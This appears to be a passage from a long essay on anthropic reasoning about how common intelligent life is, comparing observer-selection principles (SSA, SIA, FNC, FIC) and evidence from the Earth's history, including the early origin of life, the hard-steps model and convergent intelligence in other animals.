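So let N be the number of habitable planets in the observable universe, taken to be 10²⁰. The expected numbers of intelligent species are now 10¹⁷, 10¹¹ and 10⁵. At least one species is practically certain on all three hypotheses, so all three likelihoods are 1 and each hypothesis keeps its probability of one third. On the rare hypothesis, there are about 100,000 species, nearly all of them alone in their galaxies. Each could do the calculation for its own galaxy and wrongly conclude that the rare hypothesis is almost certainly false.

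If we include our galaxy in the evidence because we shouldn't discard what we know, we should also include the fact that *Earth* produced an intelligent species. Treating Earth as named in advance makes the likelihood p, which brings us back to Whitmire's 0.999999. There are arguments for naming the planet and for naming nothing, but naming only the galaxy is an arbitrary compromise between the two.

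### Two assumptions about observers

Philosophers have turned the disagreement about the million rooms into two principles.

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random draw from the observers that actually exist in your reference class. Any observer in the rooms is in a room where the coin landed heads three times, so you learn nothing about the coins by finding yourself in one. Likewise, any member of an intelligent species comes from a planet that produced one. As long as at least one species is practically certain to exist, SSA leaves the probability of each of our three hypotheses at one third.

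Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you give more weight to hypotheses on which more observers in your situation exist. Two-headed coins produce eight times as many people as fair ones, so you favour them by 8 to 1. If species have similar populations on average, the common hypothesis produces a million times as many observers as the borderline one and a trillion times as many as the rare one. The posteriors are about 0.999999 for common, 10⁻⁶ for borderline and 10⁻¹² for rare.

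These are the same numbers that we got by naming Earth in advance, and the ratios are the same whether we count planets in the galaxy or in the universe. Whitmire mentions SIA as a possible extra argument for easy life, while noting that it is controversial. It isn't an extra argument, because weighting the hypotheses by SIA and then applying Whitmire's likelihood would use the same evidence twice.

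SSA also leads to trouble if we apply it carelessly. If the universe contained a huge number of alien observers, a random draw from all observers would be very unlikely to pick a human, so your being human seems to be strong evidence against aliens. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) points out that the same reasoning would count against consciousness in animals and even in other people. It would favor solipsism over every rival view, because a random draw is certain to pick you if you are the only conscious being.

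### Alice exists, and Alice is selected

Two more recent methods try to avoid choosing between SSA and SIA by defining the evidence more strictly. In Neal's method, Full Non-Indexical Conditioning (FNC), you use everything you know, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher, except the "indexical" information that the person with these memories is *you*. Your evidence is that somebody with exactly these memories exists somewhere.

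Such a person is astonishingly improbable. Neal estimates that human brains could hold at least 10^(30 billion) different sets of memories, while even a crowded observable universe would have had only about 10⁴² observers. The probability that anyone has yours is therefore proportional to the number of people who might have had them. It doubles if the number of intelligent species doubles. So FNC gives the same answer as SIA in our example. (Neal shows that it generally matches SSA and SIA used together. The size of the reference class appears once on the top of the formula and once on the bottom, and cancels.)

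Brewer and colleagues think this is only half of the calculation. They call their alternative Full Indexical Conditioning (FIC), after a possibility that Neal mentioned in passing. Their reasoner is called Alice. Let M be the number of observers in the universe, and let ε be the tiny probability that any given observer has all of Alice's characteristics. Then

P(Alice exists, given M) = εM.

If we stopped here, we would have FNC. But Alice also knows that hers are the memories she is reasoning from, and they could have been somebody else's. If she might have been any of the M observers,

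P(Alice is selected, given that she exists) = 1/M.

Multiply the two and M cancels. The result is ε if there is at least one observer and zero if there are none. Alice doesn't know M, so she averages over its possible values:

P(Alice exists and is selected) = ε × P(M is at least 1) = ε × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ].

Since ε is the same on every hypothesis, it drops out. What remains is the likelihood we reached earlier by asking for at least one species somewhere, with N as the number of suitable sites in the whole universe. (Brewer and colleagues write p as the product of two probabilities, one for life and one for observers once there is life.)

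The same method shows formally why being in a particular galaxy gives us no evidence about p. Suppose each species has m members. The chance that Alice exists in a particular galaxy with 10⁹ planets is about 10⁹ × p × m × ε. The chance that she is then selected from everyone on 10²⁰ planets is about 1 ÷ (10²⁰ × p × m). The product of these chances is 10⁻¹¹ × ε, which does not depend on p.

Brewer and colleagues suggest imagining a computer simulation of a universe, so nobody needs to believe that Alice was literally drawn from a hat. If observers arise, the program picks one at random and prints their details. If none arise, it reports that there were none. From a printout of somebody's details, you learn that the simulated universe wasn't empty, and very little else about p. A different program might pick a *planet* at random and report whether it was inhabited. If it was, that would be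 strong evidence for a high p, as Whitmire argues and SIA implies. The dispute is about which program our situation resembles.

FIC still needs a reference class, because Alice has to be selected from some group. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of group doesn't affect the conclusion if the group is large enough for the question. Suppose Alice has spent her life in a cell and knows only that she was born in Wales and that the USA also exists. If she starts with a uniform prior for the Welsh share of the two countries' combined population, her birth in Wales raises the probability that Wales is the larger from 1/2 to 3/4. Selecting her from a bigger group, such as everyone in the United Kingdom and North America, adds more unknown fractions to the formula but doesn't change what she learns about that share. However, if the group contains only Alice, her chance of being selected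 is 1, the second factor disappears, and FIC reduces to FNC.

| How we treat our existence | Common (10⁻³) | Borderline (10⁻⁹) | Rare (10⁻¹⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter: likelihood 1 for every p | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| At least one species in this galaxy | 0.61 | 0.39 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| At least one species among 10²⁰ planets (also SSA and FIC) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Earth named in advance (also SIA and FNC) | 0.999999 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹² |

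FIC also explains the mistake in using SSA to argue that aliens don't exist because we are human. That argument includes the factor 1/M, which favours small populations, but omits the factor εM, which favours large ones. Using SSA alone takes Alice's existence for granted, so the priors must already reflect how probable her existence is under each hypothesis. FIC doesn't remove the problem entirely. Brewer and colleagues concede that being human is still weak evidence that humans make up a large share of all conscious beings, and that solipsism still fits this evidence best.

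### The Presumptuous Philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In Neal's version, physicists have two equally plausible theories of the universe, one predicting ten trillion intelligent species and the other predicting ten. They plan an experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because the first theory is already a trillion times more likely. If the experiment favours the second theory, she will conclude that somebody made a mistake, since mistakes happen much more often than once in a trillion times.

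In our example, too, SIA can outweigh strong evidence that intelligence is rare. Suppose astronomers examined 10,000 habitable planets and established that none had ever produced an intelligent species. The chance of that result would be about 1 in 22,000 if p were 10⁻³, whereas the result would be practically certain if p were 10⁻⁹. Most people would abandon the common hypothesis (p = 10⁻³) at once. But a supporter of SIA, who favoured it over the borderline hypothesis (p = 10⁻⁹) by a million to one before the survey, would still favour it by about 45 to 1.

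FNC has the same problem. Brewer and colleagues give Alice a log-uniform prior for the probability that life starts on a planet. The FNC likelihood exactly cancels the extra weight this prior gives to small values, so she becomes 99.9% sure that the probability is above one in a thousand. She could work this out in her cell, without ever having seen the sky. Brewer and colleagues consider this reason enough to reject FNC.

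*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* argues that the philosopher is right if the two theories were equally plausible before we considered the number of observers. Her conclusion seems absurd partly because we often shouldn't find such theories equally plausible. For example, the claim that every planet has an unimaginable number of copies on "other planes" has a prior probability so tiny that it would cancel out the extra observers. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* argues instead that SIA has no compelling support apart from its usefulness in blocking one argument about human extinction, and that the Presumptuous Philosopher remains a serious problem for it.

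Neal replies to the objection by distinguishing two cases. The philosopher's theories might differ in how large the universe is, or in how densely intelligent species occur in a universe of a given size. Neal finds no clear answer in the first case, because we have little basis for any prior about the size of the universe. He thinks the philosopher is right in the second case, which includes our question about p.

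For his argument, he imagines that a few intelligent beings made of plasma live in the atmosphere of every star, whatever the value of p. The ones in our Sun would have existed even if the Earth had stayed lifeless, so no selection effect biased what they saw when they looked at it. They saw one planet produce an intelligent species, which had a probability of p, so they should now strongly favour the common hypothesis. If we talked to them and shared all our evidence, it would be odd if we then disagreed with them about p.

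A supporter of SSA can avoid the disagreement by putting plasma beings and planet dwellers in one reference class. The plasma beings then begin with a bias towards small values of p, because they would be less typical observers in a universe full of planet dwellers. Our existence cancels that bias, and the two groups agree. But the size of the bias depends on how many plasma beings there are. If each star had trillions of them, so that they vastly outnumbered planet dwellers on every hypothesis, the bias would vanish and both groups would favour high values of p. Rejecting the philosopher therefore means accepting a conclusion about planets that depends on the population of the stars, which seems irrelevant.

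Neal adds that high values of p stop being attractive once species can interfere with each other. For you to exist, humans had to evolve, and no other species could have colonised the Earth first. Since you also remember no contact with aliens, nobody can have made themselves obvious. If x is the expected number of species that would have interfered in one of these ways, the probability that someone with your memories exists is proportional to

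p × e^(−x).

Since x rises in proportion to p, this is highest when x is 1. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the species our galaxy produces would have interfered by now. On the common hypothesis, we should expect 100 such species, and the chance that there are none is e⁻¹⁰⁰. The probability of 0.999999 then moves from the common hypothesis to the borderline one. This conclusion is still very confident, but it uses an observation that Alice could not have made in her cell.

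Neal acknowledges another weakness of FNC. In an infinite universe, somebody with your exact memories would exist for any p above zero, so their existence would be no evidence about p. He suggests ignoring infinity for now, as people do in everyday life.

### A lower limit from a single civilisation

Even if we reject SIA, our existence counts against values of p so low that we would expect no intelligent species anywhere. Baak and Snoek turn this into a numerical limit on n, the expected number of civilizations in the Drake equation, applied to the whole observable universe. The chance of at least one civilization is 1 − e^(−n), which is 5% when n is 0.051, so they rule out lower values at the 95% confidence level.

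Scaling down by the number of stars gives a lower limit of only 8 × 10⁻¹³ civilisations for our galaxy. A theory can therefore predict less than a trillionth of a civilisation in the Milky Way and still be compatible with our existence.

Baak and Snoek also reinterpret Frank and Sullivan's 2016 figure for species that have *ever* existed. If p were 2.5 × 10⁻²⁴, a technological species would appear in only one out of a hundred reruns of the observable universe's history. Frank and Sullivan used this value as the threshold below which humanity is probably alone, whereas Baak and Snoek treat it as a 99% lower limit on p itself. Our rare hypothesis sets p at 10⁻¹⁵, which is 400 million times that limit.

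Baak and Snoek present this as an application of Whitmire's argument, but they use a different likelihood. Whitmire asks how probable life was on one particular planet, the early Earth. If Baak and Snoek had done the same, their 95% limit would have been a 5% chance *per planet*, which implies 50 million civilisations in a galaxy with a billion habitable planets. They instead calculate the probability of at least one civilisation somewhere, as Brewer and colleagues do. Their limit is therefore much safer than they suggest, because one can accept it while rejecting Whitmire's case against Carter.

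They then apply the limit to their re-run of the 2018 model by Sandberg and colleagues, and discard every draw that falls below it:

| Chance that n is below 1 | Before the limit | After the limit |
|---|---|---|
| In the galaxy | 48% | 32% |
| In the observable universe | 26% | 2.4% |

These figures imply that the limit removes about 24% of all draws. When a draw leaves the observable universe empty, the expected number of civilisations there is usually far below one. It is below a ten-billionth in roughly half of these draws, and nearly all the draws that leave the observable universe empty fall below the limit. Many of the draws that leave only the *galaxy* empty predict plenty of civilisations elsewhere, so the limit does not remove them.

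Discarding draws is cruder than applying Bayes' theorem, which would multiply each draw's weight by the probability of our existence, 1 − e^(−n). A draw with n = 0.06 keeps its full weight under Baak and Snoek's test, although our existence would then have a probability of only 6%. If the draws are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale just below n = 1, Bayesian weighting would reduce the 2.4% to less than 1% and barely change the 32%.

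The choice of the observable universe matters much more. Baak and Snoek reject a limit based on the galaxy because the number of civilisations depends on all the available stars, which they take to be the stars in the observable universe. But the observable universe has an edge only because light from farther away has not had time to reach us. We have no reason to think that planets stop there, and a species beyond the edge would be just as able to wonder about its own existence. Baak and Snoek's argument against counting only the stars in the galaxy therefore also applies to counting only those in the observable universe.

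We can add a fourth hypothesis to our example, in which p is 10⁻³⁰. Among 10²⁰ planets, we should then expect a ten-billionth of a species, so our existence seems to rule this hypothesis out. If the whole universe has 10⁴⁰ planets, everything we can observe stays the same, but we should expect ten billion species, and our existence is no evidence against the hypothesis.

The same extension undoes most of Baak and Snoek's result. If the universe is 10²⁰ times as large as the part we can see, their limit falls by a factor of 10²⁰. A rough calculation with their distributions then puts the chance of being alone at about 22% for the observable universe and about 45% for the galaxy. In an infinite universe, the limit disappears and the chances return to the original 26% and 48%. Neal reported in 2006 that most cosmological theories at the time favoured an infinite universe. The drop to 2.4% therefore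 depends on assuming that there are few or no habitable planets beyond our horizon.

### A second civilisation, at 42% or 63%

Baak and Snoek also ask how likely it is that we have company in the observable universe if n is exactly 1. They choose this value as a cautious baseline. It isn't an estimate that our existence singles out, since 1 − e^(−n) keeps rising as n increases. Their answer is

[1 − 2e^(−1)] ÷ [1 − e^(−1)] ≈ 42%.

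The top line is the chance of at least two civilisations, and the bottom line is the chance of at least one.

But suppose we condition on a civilisation existing on one particular planet, such as Earth, rather than on at least one existing somewhere. The other planets are independent of it, and there are so many that the expected number of civilisations among them is still practically 1. The chance that at least one of them has a civilisation is therefore 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%.

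To see where the difference comes from, imagine a thousand universes, each with an expected number of 1:

| Civilisations in the universe | Number of universes | Total civilisations in them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | 0 |
| 1 | 368 | 368 |
| 2 | 184 | 368 |
| 3 | 61 | 184 |
| 4 or more | 19 | 80 |

If we pick a universe at random from the 632 that aren't empty, the chance that it has two or more civilisations is 42% (264 out of 632). If we instead pick a civilisation at random from the thousand that exist, the chance that it shares its universe with another is 63% (632 out of 1,000). Naming a planet has the same effect as picking a civilisation, because a universe with three civilisations is three times as likely to have one on that planet as a universe with only one.

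SSA and FIC give a 42% chance of a civilisation on some planet other than Earth, while SIA and FNC give 63%. The lower figure is strange because, on Baak and Snoek's calculation, learning that we exist reduces the chance from 63% to 42%, although nothing that happened here could have affected those other planets. A plasma being in the Sun would put the chance at 63% both before and after humans evolved.

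When we know n, the choice between the two methods never changes the answer by more than a factor of two. The choice matters far more when we don't know p. In the example with three hypotheses, SIA favours common intelligence over rare intelligence by a trillion to one, while SSA favours neither.

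## What the history of life on Earth adds

Our existence alone is weak evidence about p unless we accept SIA. But we also know roughly when life on Earth began, when its major innovations appeared, and which of them appeared more than once. Many of these facts could have been different and we would still exist, so they may be better evidence.

### An early start

Zircon crystals show that Earth had liquid water about 4.4 billion years ago. The oldest undisputed fossils, microbes from Western Australia, are 3.465 billion years old, and some possible traces of life are as old as 4.1 billion years. Earth should stay habitable for more than 5 billion years in total, so life seems to have started quickly, which might suggest that it starts easily.

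Suppose a mountaintop café is eight hours' walk from the nearest town and closes at 6 p.m. The path opens at 5 a.m., so every walker who reaches the café in time set off between 5 and 10. The owner can't conclude from this that the townspeople are early risers, because she never meets anyone who set off later. But if people set off at random times, the start times of the walkers she meets should be spread evenly between 5 and 10. Only one in twenty of those walkers would have left before 5.15, so if the first one she asks did, she has some evidence that the townspeople rise early.

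Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, asks what would follow if evolution always needed 3.7 billion years to get from the first life to a species that can work out when life began. The brightening Sun will probably destroy Earth's biosphere in about 0.9 billion years. On a planet like ours, life would therefore have to start within the first 1.6 billion years for such a species to evolve in time. That species would find a fairly early start whether life usually begins quickly or almost never begins. So Earth's history is evidence that life begins quickly only because life here began near the start of those 1.6 billion years.

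### How much depends on the prior

Researchers usually model the origin of life as an event with a constant average rate λ, so the chance that it has happened by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). In 2002 Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis used this kind of model to argue, with 95% confidence, that the probability of life starting on a suitable planet is above 13%. Brewer re-examined the evidence in 2008 and called it "far from conclusive". According to Brewer and colleagues, the earlier confidence came largely from a prior that Lineweaver and Davis had not meant to favour high values. This is an easy mistake to make because even a uniform prior favours them.

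Brewer switched to a log-uniform prior for λ. His likelihood for life starting at time t_a, given that it started before the present time t_now, is

λe^(−λt_a) ÷ [1 − e^(−λt_now)].

If life took 0.5 billion years to start and the Earth is 4.5 billion years old, this likelihood peaks at about 0.74, when λ is about two per billion years. As λ approaches zero, it levels off at 1/4.5, or 0.22. The peak likelihood is therefore only 3.3 times the likelihood at a rate so low that life starts on one planet in a trillion trillion.

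Spiegel and Turner reached a similar conclusion in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011), and their results differed sharply from those of Lineweaver and Davis. They tried three priors: uniform in λ, uniform in the logarithm of λ, and uniform in the average waiting time 1/λ. If λ lies between 0.001 and 1,000 per billion years, the prior uniform in λ gives a 99.9% chance that life typically starts within a billion years. The prior uniform in waiting time gives a 99.9% chance that it typically takes longer, and the log-uniform prior gives 50%. Life's early start on one planet is far too weak as evidence to make people with such different priors agree.

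### Odds of 13 to 1

Spiegel and Turner also had to guess how long evolution takes to produce intelligence after life begins, and tried 1, 2 and 3.1 billion years. Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, treated that time as another unknown. To avoid arguments over priors for the rates, he compared two extremes, life starting quickly and life starting slowly.

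Let T be the total time for which Earth is habitable and t the time by which life had left its first evidence. Suppose that the origin of life and the later evolution of intelligence are both slow, so that each typically takes much longer than T. On the rare planets where both happen in time, every pair of waiting times that fits is equally likely. If we plot one waiting time against the other, the possible pairs fill a triangle with an area of T²/2. Life on Earth took at most t, and the time from then to us is uncertain by the same amount, so Earth lies somewhere in a small square with an area of t². The chance of landing in that square is

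t² ÷ (T²/2) = 2t²/T².

Now suppose that life is fast and only intelligence is slow. Life starts almost at once, and the chance that intelligence arrives in the right interval is t/T. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the odds in favour of fast life:

T/(2t).

Kipping's T is 5.3 billion years. If we accept the traces from 4.1 billion years ago, t is 0.3 billion years and the odds are 8.7 to 1. (The formula is slightly different when t is large, as it is for the Australian fossils.)

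| Earliest evidence of life | Age, billion years | Minimum odds that life starts fast |
|---|---|---|
| Undisputed microfossils, Australia | 3.465 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Stromatolites, Greenland | 3.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon in zircon crystals (disputed) | 4.1 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Last universal common ancestor | 4.2 | 13 to 1 |

These odds are minimums because they would rise if intelligence evolved faster. Kipping found odds of only 3 to 2 that intelligence itself would rarely evolve again if we could rerun Earth's history.

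The oldest date in the table comes from a 2024 study that used genes and fossils to date the ancestor of all known life. If that date is right, life must have begun even earlier. According to *The unreasonable likelihood of being* (2025), this ancestor already had a metabolism much like that of modern microbes and an early immune system, and it lived in a community of other microbes. Kipping emphasises that odds of 13 to 1 exceed the usual threshold for "strong" evidence, which is 10 to 1. The odds stay above 11 to 1 however long Earth remains habitable, and fall only to 10 to 1 if a forgotten civilisation arose in the Cambrian period, 535 million years ago. If life began on Mars and travelled here, the odds are 9 to 1.

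If fast and slow life seemed equally likely beforehand, Kipping's odds of 13 to 1 make fast life 93% likely. In the 2018 model by Sandberg and colleagues, life started easily in about half of the draws and almost never in the other half. Applying Kipping's odds to that model would cut the chance that we are alone in the galaxy from 52% to roughly 16%. But someone who began with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of slow life would still favour it by about 8 to 1.

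Kipping acknowledges that the date of the common ancestor may prove wrong and that Earth's conditions may be extremely rare. Another weakness is that life may be able to start only on a young planet. If the opportunity lasts half a billion years, life starts early on every inhabited planet, however rarely it starts. The same geometry then gives odds of only about 2.3 to 1. In 2020, Kipping defended his assumption of a constant rate by arguing that life caused much of the change in Earth's environment, so the change came too late to matter. That is true of oxygen, but life did not cool the planet or end the heavy meteorite bombardment.

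### Three likelihoods in one

Brewer's likelihood and Kipping's differ, and it might seem that one of them must be wrong. Brewer and colleagues show that both are parts of a longer formula, which they derive by asking how probable it is that their reasoner Alice exists and is selected. (They simplify Kipping's model by leaving out the separate rate for intelligence.) With N habitable planets in the universe, each habitable for a time T, the likelihood is proportional to the product of three factors:

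- 1 − e^(−NλT), the chance that life starts anywhere;
- [1 − e^(−λt_now)] ÷ [1 − e^(−λT)], which accounts for our living at the present time;
- λe^(−λt_a) ÷ [1 − e^(−λt_now)], which accounts for life having started at t_a.

In 2008, Brewer used only the last factor because he treated our existence and the present date as known. Kipping's model uses the last two factors. Either choice is valid as long as the prior reflects whatever the likelihood leaves out.

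The factor for the present date makes little difference. If T is 10 billion years, it favours fast life by at most 2.2 to 1, which raises Brewer's ratio of 3.3 to about 7.4. The factor for life anywhere excludes only extremely low rates. With 10²⁰ planets, the full likelihood is almost flat as λ falls from 10⁻² to 10⁻²⁰ per billion years, so within that range the date of the first life can barely help us distinguish a galaxy full of microbes from one with a single living planet.

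The derivation assumes that every inhabited planet has the same number of observers. Brewer and colleagues concede that this may be unrealistic, since observers might have more time to multiply on a planet where life starts early.

### Hard steps and the time left over

Intelligence took about 4 billion years to evolve, and the Sun will leave Earth habitable for about one billion more. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (2022) explains that this similarity is odd because life and stars evolve through different processes, so their timescales should be unrelated.

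Carter noticed the coincidence in 1983 and considered three possibilities. If intelligence typically evolves much faster than a star ages, we should have appeared when the Sun was young. If it typically takes about as long, the match is a fluke. If it typically takes much longer, most planets never produce intelligence, and the few that do must produce it before their stars make them uninhabitable, probably rather late. Carter chose the last possibility and proposed that our evolution included one or more hard steps, transitions whose expected waiting time is much longer than a planet stays habitable. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) describes such a step as "against the odds within the allowed time".

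If a single step has a low rate λ, the chance that it happens by time t is about λt. Two steps would both happen with probability λ₁t × λ₂t if their order didn't matter, but only half of those cases have them in the right order, so the probability is λ₁λ₂t²/2. For n steps, it is

λ₁λ₂ … λₙ × tⁿ/n!

Now consider only the planets that complete all n steps within the habitable time T. To find the share that finish by time t, we divide the expression for t by the same expression for T. The rates and the n! cancel, which leaves

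(t/T)ⁿ.

The average finishing time is nT/(n + 1), so the average time left over is

T/(n + 1).

It is as if somebody threw n darts at random at a line of length T. The darts divide the line into n + 1 pieces, all with the same average length.

If T is 5.5 billion years and one billion of them remain, n + 1 should be about 5.5, which suggests four or five hard steps. Carter originally assumed that Earth would last as long as the Sun, about 10 billion years, and that half of that time remained, which gave him one step, or two at most. If the biosphere has 1.8 billion years left, as a 2024 climate study suggests, the best estimate is two or three steps.

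One leftover gap can't determine n very precisely, though. With one hard step, there is an 18% chance that a billion years or less would remain, and with twelve, there is a 9% chance that a billion years or more would remain. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) reviews estimates that vary as a result. Andrew Watson's best fit was four steps, Carter later preferred five or six, and David Waltham found that up to twelve were compatible with the evidence.

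The most popular candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells (those with a nucleus), animals and humans. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. This spacing is more even than the hard-steps model predicts, although people often cite it in favour of the model. Five random points in a span of 5.5 billion years leave gaps that average 0.92 billion years, with a standard deviation of nearly 0.8 billion. The actual gaps have a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion years. The evenness may be due to chance, or people may have chosen candidates that looked well spaced.

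Hard steps also weaken Kipping's argument about early life. His odds of T/(2t) assume that only one slow step followed the origin of life. If k hard steps followed it, the odds become

T ÷ [(k + 1)t].

If four more steps must follow the origin of life, the 13 to 1 ratio falls to about 5 to 1. Life then has to start early to leave time for them, so an early start is less surprising even if life rarely starts.

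### The same timetable at a ten-thousandth of the probability

The time left over depends on n but not on how hard the steps are. Suppose intelligence requires four steps, each with an average waiting time of 50 billion years. The chance of completing all four in 5.5 billion years is about

(5.5/50)⁴ ÷ 24 ≈ 6 in a million.

If each step is ten times harder, the chance falls by a factor of 10⁴, but the planets that succeed have the same history on average:

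| Average wait for each of four steps | p | Np, if N is one billion | Average time left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion years | 6 in a million | 6,000 | 1.1 billion years |
| 500 billion years | 6 in 10 billion | 0.6 | 1.1 billion years |
| 5,000 billion years | 6 in 100 trillion | 0.00006 | 1.1 billion years |

So even if we knew there were exactly four hard steps, we couldn't say whether the galaxy should produce thousands of intelligent species or none. A supporter of SIA would favour the first row over the second by 10,000 to 1, but not because of anything in the fossil record.

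Carter assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead assume four transitions (life, complex cells, sex and intelligence) and estimate how long each should take on average. They use a log-uniform prior for each average time and correct for the fact that we could only observe a planet where all four had happened. They conclude that the average times probably exceed Earth's habitable lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude, and that intelligent life is therefore exceptionally rare.

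The "many orders of magnitude" depend heavily on the prior. As the average times go to infinity, the likelihood approaches a constant above zero, so the fossil record rules out very short times but not long ones. For example, complex cells took well over a billion years to evolve after life began, which would be very surprising if the average wait were less than 0.1 billion years. Suppose we start with a log-uniform prior from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁰ billion years and discard everything below 0.1 billion. Eleven powers of ten remain, and nine of them are above 10 billion years. If the prior extends to 10¹⁰⁰ billion years, that share rises from 82% to 98%, although the fossil evidence is the same. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of bounds introduces an assumption. They defend including very long times because a transition might need a rare combination of many separate changes.

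Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also predict that planets around red stars are uninhabitable, which astronomers can test. With four hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long has 2⁴, or 16, times the chance of producing intelligence. Small red stars live much longer than the Sun and vastly outnumber stars like it, so if their planets were habitable, most observers should live around red stars, and we don't. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) likewise notes that under the hard-steps model our yellow Sun is an unlikely home, unless planets that always turn the same face to their star can't support life. If such planets can keep liquid water on their night sides, as Wandel argues, that would count against the hard-steps model.

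### Did evolution wait for oxygen?

All these calculations assume that each transition could happen at any time after the previous one. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, reject this assumption. They propose that there may have been no hard steps, and that we evolved late because Earth took a long time to become suitable for us.

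Oxygen is the main example. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59% of the present oxygen level, and open fires need about 88%. The atmosphere has reliably contained that much for only about 400 million years, the last 9% of its history. Complex cells and animals need far less oxygen, but the atmosphere had almost none until about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago.

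If we count from 400 million years ago, humans no longer seem to have appeared late. The period in which people could live on Earth would then last about 1.4 billion years, and we appeared after 0.4 billion, with a billion remaining. If our evolution had required one hard step in that period, 0.7 billion years would remain on average, and if it had required two, less than 0.5 billion would. Counted this way, our timing gives no evidence of even one hard step.

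Believers in hard steps also point out that each candidate step seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues reply that something can look unique without being improbable. The first species to acquire an ability may use up the opportunities and so prevent others from following. For example, the first microbes to make oxygen by photosynthesis may have outcompeted any rivals before those rivals evolved the full chemistry. It is also possible that several lineages acquired the ability and all but one died out.

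Biologists long thought that complex cells had only once turned a captured bacterium into a permanent part of themselves that carries out photosynthesis, in the ancestor of plants and most algae. But they then found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same within the last 140 million years. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly not know they had existed. In 2006 Geerat Vermeij found that supposedly unique innovations are significantly more likely than repeated ones to be over 540 million years old, as we would expect if the evidence of other cases had been lost over time.

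This is a good reason to distrust the label "happened once", but oxygen can't explain when life began or when photosynthesis began to release oxygen, since both happened without it. It may not fully explain when animals appeared either, since on some estimates there was enough oxygen for them hundreds of millions of years earlier. Even if a step had to wait a long time for the right conditions, it could still have been difficult once they arrived.

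A deeper difficulty is that Earth took about 4 billion years to build up its oxygen, which is close to the 5.5 billion years the Sun allows. This is Carter's coincidence again, with oxygen in place of intelligence. Even if most planets needed 100 billion years, observers would still find themselves on one where the oxygen came just in time. Mills and colleagues accept that improbable changes in the environment would amount to "geologic" hard steps. But they argue that once photosynthesis had begun to release oxygen, the rise to modern levels may have been only a matter of time, and that other planets may go through it much faster than Earth did. Nobody knows yet whether this is right, and they explicitly do not claim to have refuted Carter's model.

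In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (2025), Watson lists alternatives to hard steps, including the slow reshaping of the environment and a long series of innovations that follow predictably from one another. If evolution needed a thousand such innovations, each taking 4 million years on average, intelligence would take 4 billion years, with a standard deviation of only about 130 million. This would explain our late arrival without luck, but again only if the total happened to match the lifetime of the Sun. Watson still finds the hard-steps model attractive, partly because it gives the simplest explanation for the absence of other civilisations. That absence is a reason to believe the model, but if we use it that way, we can't count it again as separate evidence.

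Telescope observations may eventually settle part of the dispute. If Mills and colleagues are right, astronomers should find oxygen in the atmospheres of many old Earth-like planets. If life starts easily but photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen is unlikely, they should find many living planets with almost no oxygen. If life itself is unlikely to start, they should find few signs of it anywhere.

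### Clever animals outside our family

We were bound to find that our own ancestors evolved large brains, but we could have existed even if crows and octopuses had never become intelligent. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that an ability which evolved separately in a lineage that isn't ancestral to us largely escapes the observation selection effect, so we can treat it as ordinary evidence.

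Such evidence can be strong. If 1,000 animal lineages split from ours long ago, each with a probability r of evolving clever tool users, the chance that at least one has done so is 0.1% when r is one in a million and 95% when r is 0.3%. Finding one clever lineage would therefore favour the higher value by about 950 to 1, compared with Kipping's minimum of 13 to 1 for the early start of life.

The earlier two lineages separated, the more independently their intelligence evolved. Chimpanzees use tools, but they shared an ancestor with us only about six or seven million years ago and may have inherited much of their intelligence from it, so they hardly count as a second case. Crows use tools and solve puzzle boxes, and they evolved most of the necessary intelligence separately, since the last ancestor we share with them lived about 300 million years ago. Octopuses also use tools, and the last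 ancestor they share with us was probably a tiny marine worm that lived more than 500 million years ago.

In a review of animal intelligence, Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke found no higher mental ability in humans that lacks a precursor in other species. Mills and colleagues cite this as a reason to doubt that human intelligence was a hard step.

The octopus is good evidence that evolution can get from a worm to a clever animal without extraordinary luck, but it isn't evidence of how hard it was to get to the worm, because octopuses, crows and people all inherited the same genetic code, complex cells, animal body and simple nervous system. If any of those was a fluke, we all share it. We also share a planet, so if clever animals need some rare feature of Earth, such as its long supply of oxygen, they could evolve many times here and almost nowhere else.

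### Why only one species built a radio

Crows and octopuses show some intelligence, but only humans have built radios. Biologists have long disagreed about what this implies for intelligence elsewhere. In 1964 George Gaylord Simpson argued that evolution depends on so many accidents, and has so little tendency towards intelligence, that anything like humans is extremely unlikely on other planets. Ernst Mayr later made the same case, arguing that only one of the roughly 50 billion species that have lived on Earth developed high intelligence.

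Mayr's number does not support his conclusion. If each species had a one in 50 billion chance of becoming intelligent, a planet with 50 billion species would produce one intelligent species on average, and about 63% of such planets would produce at least one. To show that p is small, Mayr would need to know that the chance per species is far below one in 50 billion. He can't learn that from Earth, because he could only have existed on a planet where at least one species became intelligent.

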